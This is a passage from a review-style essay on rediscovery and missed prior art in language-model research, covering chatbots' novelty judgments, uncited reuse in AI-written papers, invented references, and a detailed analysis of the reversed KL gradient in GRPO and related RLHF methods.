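Chatbots can also make the opposite mistake and exaggerate what earlier papers did. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked chatbots about 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a language-modelling conference. The papers appeared after the models were trained and were excluded from the models' searches. When asked for a yes-or-no judgment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly called 98% of the questions unstudied, but in ordinary answers it made this clear for only 8%. It usually acknowledged that the question was open but described related work as having already answered most of it.

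Six current models made 43 claims that an earlier paper nearly answered the question, and 34 of them were wrong. When Zyskind had the same models check those papers separately, with the full text where available, they rejected 31 of the 34. The presence of a closely related paper was a large part of the cause. In a separate set of open questions, replacing the closest paper with one that shared only the topic cut the share of hedged answers from 61% to 33%.

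The experiment treats acceptance by reviewers as evidence that a question was new, but this evidence can be misleading, as ICML's acceptance of the ReMax paper shows. A few of the matches counted as false might therefore be real, although the models' second checks suggest that most are false.

Models were much more reliable when an earlier paper did answer the question and was available to them. The six models made this clear in 88–100% of their ordinary answers. The main danger is in near misses, where a chatbot's summary could lead someone to wrongly accuse an author of repeating earlier work. Zyskind addressed this by building each answer from the model's yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the cited papers, which raised Astra's rate of clear answers from 8% to 95%.

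### Copying in AI-written research

Language models can also produce rediscoveries. They train on many papers and can reproduce a method without citing its source, and the person who requested the research may not recognize the method.

In *All That Glitters Is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi asked 13 experts to search existing work for the ideas in 50 research documents written by language models, rather than rate how original the documents seemed. The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed a significant part of one, without crediting the source. Gupta and Pruthi asked the original papers' authors to confirm the matches, which makes this stronger evidence than a general impression of similarity. However, the sample is small and the models are now old.

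One experiment suggests that automated judges can miss a lack of originality that an expert notices. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ideas from only the name of a research area. A computer science professor judged 30 of them, each paired with an idea from a highly rated ICLR paper, without knowing which were which. The professor preferred the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ones novel. The best automated judge had failed to pick the human idea in 25 of these pairs.

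Sternlicht and colleagues chose those 25 pairs because the judge had failed on them, so the pairs do not show how often it fails. The generator was also an older model with no access to the literature, and an idea can fall below a conference's standard of novelty without copying anything. But many AI research systems use such judges to decide which ideas to pursue, and the judges' verdicts are unstable. Telling a judge that reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel could change its verdict on more than half of the same pairs.

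The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers, includes a novelty check. Liu and Zhai tested the check with a small language model. Adding an exact copy of a paper to the literature lowered the paper's novelty score only 70% of the time, and the check did no better than chance on claims spread over several papers. A system with such a check could repeat published work and label it new.

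Gusev and Bernal Neira describe newer cases in mathematics. In one project, a system based on Google's Gemini screened 700 problems from a list associated with Paul Erdős and flagged 212 candidate solutions. People graded 200 of these and found that 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful, and most of those were rediscoveries. In another project, which extracted open problems from 51,000 papers, experts reviewed 15 results, one of which later turned out to be known.

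The two rates are not comparable, because problems that have already been solved somewhere may be the easiest on the list to solve. Alignment research could be harder to check than either, because few of its problems have an agreed statement and solution, and an old method can reappear under a new name.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran large groups of agents, mostly on optimization theory and physical science. They told the agents to look for results absent from the literature and to have other agents review what they found. Within weeks the agents had produced more results than the two researchers could check, and the researchers do not claim that all of them are new. Agents can now produce a result in less time than it takes to find out whether it has already been published.

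### Invented references

A model that writes a reference from memory generates it word by word, like any other text, and can combine a plausible title with real authors who never wrote such a paper. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder found that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 supplied did not exist, compared with 18% for GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. In 2024, the developers of the AI Scientist also reported invented citations.

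Retrieval largely prevents models from inventing references. OpenNovelty and ScholarPeer take their references from search results, and OpenNovelty also checks that it retrieved every paper in its map of the field. A real reference can still fail to support the claim attached to it. In the NovGauge tests, models seldom made up evidence, but many of their quotations failed to back up the explanations that came with them. Checking that a paper contains a particular method requires reading it, which takes longer than the few seconds needed to confirm that the paper exists.

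### Influence, intent and credit

A novelty check compares documents, so it can identify uncited reuse but cannot determine whether the earlier paper influenced the later one. OpenNovelty looks for passages of at least 30 words that closely resemble another paper's. Long copied passages would be good evidence of influence, much stronger than a shared formula.

AI-written research leaves better records than human research in one respect, because logs can show which papers an agent opened. But what the agent drew from its training does not appear in the logs. Asking the model does not settle this either, since a model that can name the earlier paper may still have derived the method independently.

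Language models are even less able to determine whether a citation was left out on purpose. A model comparing Redwood Research's post on causal scrubbing with Geiger's papers would find the missing citation, but not that the team had forgotten to include it.

A match also doesn't determine how much credit the earlier authors deserve. A program could put the papers behind RLOO in chronological order, from VIMCO to Ahmadian's experiments, and mark the terms they share. But experts who agree on every date can still disagree about whether the first idea, a simpler formula or the later experiments matter most, because this is a value judgment.

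## What rediscovery costs and what it contributes

Overlooking an earlier paper can do harm in four ways. Researchers may repeat a mistake that older work already corrected, or leave out the comparison that would show whether their method beats its predecessor. Other people may then spend time working out that the two methods are the same. The earlier researchers also lose credit. A missing citation is direct evidence only of lost credit, so the other three harms need separate evidence.

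### The wrong gradient in GRPO

RLHF normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. DeepSeek moved it into the loss, the quantity that a program differentiates during training, to keep the calculation of advantages simple. GRPO estimates the penalty for each sampled token with a formula from a blog post by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper. For a token $y$, let $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$. The formula is

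$$k_3=u-1-\log u$$

The estimator $k_3$ works well for measuring KL divergence. Over the policy's own samples, $u$ averages to 1, so $k_3$ averages to exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The estimate is never negative, and it is usually less noisy than the plain log-ratio $-\log u$, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, according to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026).

Training uses the gradient of the estimate, however, and that is $\nabla_\theta k_3=(1-u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$. On average the 1 contributes nothing, by the identity behind baselines. What remains is

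$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. The intended gradient is $\mathbb{E}[-\log u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]$.

Tang and Munos (2025) explain the cause in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. The average of $k_3$ depends on $\theta$ both through the formula and through the policy's sampling probabilities, but differentiating a sampled value accounts only for the formula. Using the plain log-ratio in the loss is even worse, because its gradient averages to zero and the penalty has no effect on average.

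The two penalties give a sampled token quite different weights. A positive weight makes the token less likely and a negative one makes it more likely.

| Policy's probability for the token, compared with the reference model's | Intended weight, $-\log u$ | GRPO's weight, $1-u$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times lower | −4.6 | −99 |
| 10 times lower | −2.3 | −9 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times higher | 2.3 | 0.9 |
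| 100 times higher | 4.6 | 0.99 |

GRPO's penalty hardly grows as the policy makes a token far more likely than the reference model did, but a single sample of a token that the policy has made far less likely can produce a huge update. When the policy and the reference model give a token nearly equal probabilities, the two weights are almost the same.

The best policy changes too. In place of the exponential tilt, Tang and Munos give

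$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Take two one-token responses with rewards 1 and 0 that the reference model finds equally likely. With $\beta=1$ the better response gets 0.71 instead of the tilt's 0.73, which nobody would notice. With $\beta=0.1$ the worse response keeps almost 5% of the probability, whereas the tilt leaves it less than 0.01%.

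### How much the error matters in practice

Tang and Munos found no clear effect from using the gradient of $k_3$ instead of the correct gradient when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems. The policy stayed close to the reference model, where the two gradients point in nearly the same direction. They then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model by minimizing only the divergence between the two. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the gradient of $k_3$ made little progress.

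Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, found a difference in ordinary training as well. They used RLOO's baseline throughout and changed only the penalty. With $\beta=0.05$, putting the log-ratio in the reward, as older RLHF did, beat GRPO's form of the penalty for both models they tried. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training material. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 16% and 4%. They could not explain why Qwen gained more on science and Llama more on mathematics.

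GRPO's arrangement did at least train stably in those runs, whereas putting $k_3$ in the reward made training collapse. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing it word by word. It reports gradient spikes with $k_3$ and stable training with $\tfrac12(\log u)^2$, which gives a slightly biased estimate of the divergence but has the right gradient.

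The damage is limited because many developers now omit the penalty. Shah and colleagues found that a stronger penalty lowered scores and that training without one worked best on a code-reasoning task.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the direction of the KL divergence as a design choice, while Tang and Munos call GRPO's version a bug. Either direction can be a reasonable penalty, but "bug" seems the better word because DeepSeek wrote down one direction and ended up with the gradient of the other.

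DeepSeek has since corrected it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies $k_3$ by $w=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses. At the first update $w$ equals 1, so the change looks pointless, but its gradient is not zero. Expanding the product shows what happens:

$$w\,k_3=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}-w-w\log u,\qquad \nabla_\theta(w\,k_3)=-\,w\log u\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$$

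The weight is now the intended one, and $w$ adjusts for the age of the samples.

### Was the correction already in print?

The error is a cost of missed prior art only if earlier work would have prevented it. The general rule was already available. For the two-part gradient, Tang and Munos cite a 2004 textbook on simulation in finance, among other works, and Shah and colleagues cite a 2014 paper on statistical inference. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) gives the gradients for both directions of the divergence, but its divergence is between the new policy and the previous one.

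The closest precedent comes from alignment research itself. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, trained policies to match a chosen target distribution $p$ and compared several ways of measuring the mismatch. Their main theorem gives the weight that each of the policy's own samples should receive. For the divergence from the target to the policy, the weight is $-p/\pi_\theta$. For the other direction it is $\log(\pi_\theta/p)+1$. With the reference model as the target, the first expression is $-u$, which is GRPO's weight without the constant that averages away. Anyone who compared the two formulas in February 2024 could have seen which divergence GRPO was minimizing. (Go's theorem covers whole texts. GRPO adds up separate terms for each token, with beginnings that the policy wrote, and Tang and Munos show that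 this sum is not the gradient of either divergence between whole responses.)

The older practice of subtracting the KL penalty from the reward was also correct, and DeepSeek's researchers knew of it, since they describe it before departing from it. They had no reason to think the penalty's position mattered, and they would not have found one in the captioning papers, which had no KL penalty. RLOO shows that moving the penalty was unnecessary, because one can subtract it from each reward before averaging. Missing the prior art therefore contributed to the problem only indirectly, and adding the missing references to GRPO's bibliography would not have fixed the gradient.

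The correction then became a multiple discovery too. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) pointed out the reversed direction in February and suggested reweighting the samples to restore the intended one. Zhang and colleagues published their analysis a few months later, as did Tang and Munos, and *KDRL* (2025) contains another derivation. Kezhao Liu traces the mistake to choosing a formula because it measures accurately, while overlooking its role as a loss. Neither Tang and Munos nor Shah and colleagues cite Go's paper, so by the definition used here, their gradient for the reversed divergence is also uncited reuse, although their papers are otherwise careful about sources.

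### Dividing by length and by standard deviation

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Zichen Liu and others identified two more biases in GRPO and removed them in a version they called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right").

One bias comes from dividing each response's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, and one has 200 tokens and the other 2,000. Each token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.005, and each token of the long one gets −0.0005. Training therefore penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less, and the policy can drift towards longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which gives very easy and very hard questions extra influence.

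In experiments by Zichen Liu's team, removing both divisions stopped wrong answers from growing longer while accuracy stayed about the same, so the gain was mainly in efficiency. Their final 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong school students, but that score reflects the whole training recipe and is weak evidence about the effect of removing the two divisions.

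The older literature already contained the correction to GRPO's biases. REINFORCE uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is a sum over tokens with no division by length, and the 2020 captioning baseline does not divide by a standard deviation. Removing both divisions from GRPO gives that baseline, up to the constant $G/(G-1)$. Someone who started from the older formula would have had to add the divisions deliberately to introduce the biases.

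It is less certain whether they are mistakes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) argues that the uneven weighting of questions follows directly from the objective GRPO maximizes. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) finds another difficulty-dependent bias in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and proves that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this bias without removing it. DeepSeek kept the division by length in V3.2, nine months after the criticism, so its researchers evidently did not find it very harmful.

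### Comparisons that came late

A researcher who doesn't know about a predecessor can't test against it. DeepSeek compared GRPO with fine-tuning on correct answers, but not with a method that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Its results therefore can't show what the division contributed, even though that was the only new part of the advantage calculation.

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, tried to fill such gaps with what they call the most computationally intensive benchmark of RLHF algorithms to date. It took over 3,500 training runs and 30,000 hours on TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. For each algorithm they tried three values of each of three settings, after consulting the people who had developed the methods. (They count sixteen algorithms in one place and seventeen in another, and their table of results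 has eighteen rows. *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, an earlier workshop version, had sixteen.)

All runs started from Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. One task was to summarize Reddit posts, with rewards from either a learned reward model or a formula based on word overlap and length. The other was to give helpful and harmless replies, with rewards only from a learned reward model. A larger Gemma model judged each trained model against its starting point on 200 prompts.

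| Method | Introduced | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, helpful and harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2024 | 75% | 68% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 1992 | 69% | 69% |
| DPO | 2023 | 69% | 69% |
| IPO, a relative of DPO | 2023 | 69% | 51% |
| Imitating the best of several samples | 2021 | 68% | 58% |
| REINFORCE | 1992 | 64% | 67% |
| PPO | 2017 | 58% | 59% |
| Path consistency learning | 2017 | 45% | 45% |
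| Deep Q-networks | 2013 | 35% | 42% |

Spangher and colleagues conclude that several classical algorithms remain competitive, which supports Ahmadian's argument against PPO. The ranking among the leading methods means little, because with 200 prompts, chance can move a win rate by about six points either way. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a method that won every comparison would score about 70%, so the leading methods may all be near the highest score they could get. PPO's weaker performance is more convincing because it appears on both tasks.

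Even this benchmark covers only small models and omits RLOO and ReMax, the methods closest to GRPO. Spangher and colleagues also caution that some runs earned high rewards by repeating the same output. Still, a 1992 method matched DPO, and researchers would have benefited from knowing that before they developed a dozen alternatives to PPO.

### Working out which methods are the same

For questions with right and wrong answers, a little algebra shows how close the GRPO family is. Let $\hat p$ be the share of correct answers in a group, and let $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the correct and the wrong answers. Ignoring length and clipping, subtracting the group mean gives

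$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)=\sigma^2\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-),\qquad \sigma^2=\hat p\,(1-\hat p)$$

GRPO and its variants all push the model from wrong answers towards correct ones, but they weight the update differently. GRPO weights it by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, and Dr. GRPO weights it by $\sigma^2$. DAPO, another variant from 2025, skips groups in which $\sigma$ is zero, among other changes. A paper that explains this is useful, but it appeared more than two years after GRPO. Deleu's proof that relative trajectory balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL was the same kind of work, and Deleu also had to distinguish two meanings of "reward".

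Inconsistent terminology makes papers harder to compare. Tang and Munos call the divergence from the reference model to the policy "reverse", while Shah and colleagues call it "forward". A reader who relied on these labels would think the two papers disagree about what GRPO minimizes.

In their overview *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that researchers discuss training methods in a fragmented way, under historical labels, although many of the methods act on the same thing. In another overview, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes having eight papers open in browser tabs while a training run failed in another tab. These are impressions, and nobody has measured the time lost. Verma's main complaint is that each paper covers only one piece of the job, which would be true even if every paper cited its predecessors.

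### Credit that goes to the wrong place

*Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) uses DeepSeek's corrected KL penalty, calls it "the K3 estimator" and cites DeepSeek for it. The correction appears in DeepSeek's paper, but the $k_3$ estimator is Schulman's. The benchmark also misattributes path consistency learning, a 2017 method and the forerunner of Trust-PCL, to the literature on GFlowNets, which began in 2021.

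Neither slip changes a result, but the people whose work goes unmentioned lose credit. That loss may be larger for someone who published in a blog post or at a small workshop than for someone with a famous paper. The sources compared here contain no evidence about how it affected anyone's career.

### Do large fields stop accumulating?

A more serious worry is that a crowded field stops building on its best ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that as a field publishes more papers per year, citations concentrate on papers that are already highly cited, and the list of most-cited papers changes less. In electrical engineering, the top 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 5.7% when it published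 100,000. New papers rarely became highly cited by gradually gaining attention.

They suggest that overloaded readers fall back on well-known work, so a new idea is unlikely to get careful attention. This may partly explain why the captioning papers went unnoticed.

But established methods in alignment have not been hard to displace. Slides for Zhang and colleagues' conference paper list the algorithms used to train well-known models, including PPO (2017) for InstructGPT (2022), DPO (2023) for Microsoft's Phi-4 (2024), and GRPO (2024) for DeepSeek-R1 (2025). The falling citation ages in language processing don't suggest a canon fixed long ago either. However, Chu and Evans measured citations, and a field can replace its most cited papers every two years while repeating the same ideas. Their study cannot detect this repetition because a rediscovery under a new name would count as a new paper.

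### The case for repeating work

If each publication of an idea had a 20% chance of reaching a given engineer, five papers would reach about two engineers in three. Merton's point that repeated discoveries are not superfluous applies especially to a literature this size. Go's theorem was public, correct and more general than anything in the 2025 papers, yet GRPO's users went on minimizing the wrong divergence. Tang and Munos proved a special case in four lines, named the software libraries where the problem occurred and showed how to write the loss correctly, which made their paper more useful than the original to people running the code. An overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), now cites them for the warning.

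Repeating a result also tests whether it holds outside its first setting, as Ahmadian's experiments did for the averaged baseline. Groups that reach the same conclusion from different starting points are less likely to share a mistake. A new derivation can also show the purpose of an old formula, as when Mitchell and colleagues derived the DExperts formula from reinforcement learning. This supports the reader who told Casper that reframing is valuable in itself.

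Names also help, although Davis and Recht dislike them. Engineers can select "GRPO" in a training library, but not "REINFORCE with the group mean as baseline, divided by the group's standard deviation". Verma's book on training has an appendix of named concepts. It is hard to say how much the name helped, because DeepSeek also released strong models trained with the method.

Researchers could cite prior work properly and keep almost all of these benefits. The DPO paper credits the tilt to earlier work, and people still use the method and its name. Ahmadian and colleagues credited earlier work for their baseline, and most people now know it by the name they gave it. Experiments at a new scale are just as informative when they cite the earlier work, and arguably more so, since readers can see which results carried over.

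Independence is the one benefit of rediscovery that seems to require ignorance of the earlier work, because a group that has read the earlier proof may copy its mistake. But the group only needs to be ignorant while doing the work, and can search the literature before writing the paper. The search takes time, and reviewers may think less of a paper that names a close predecessor. These drawbacks fall on the group, and they don't make an uncited repetition more useful to anyone else.
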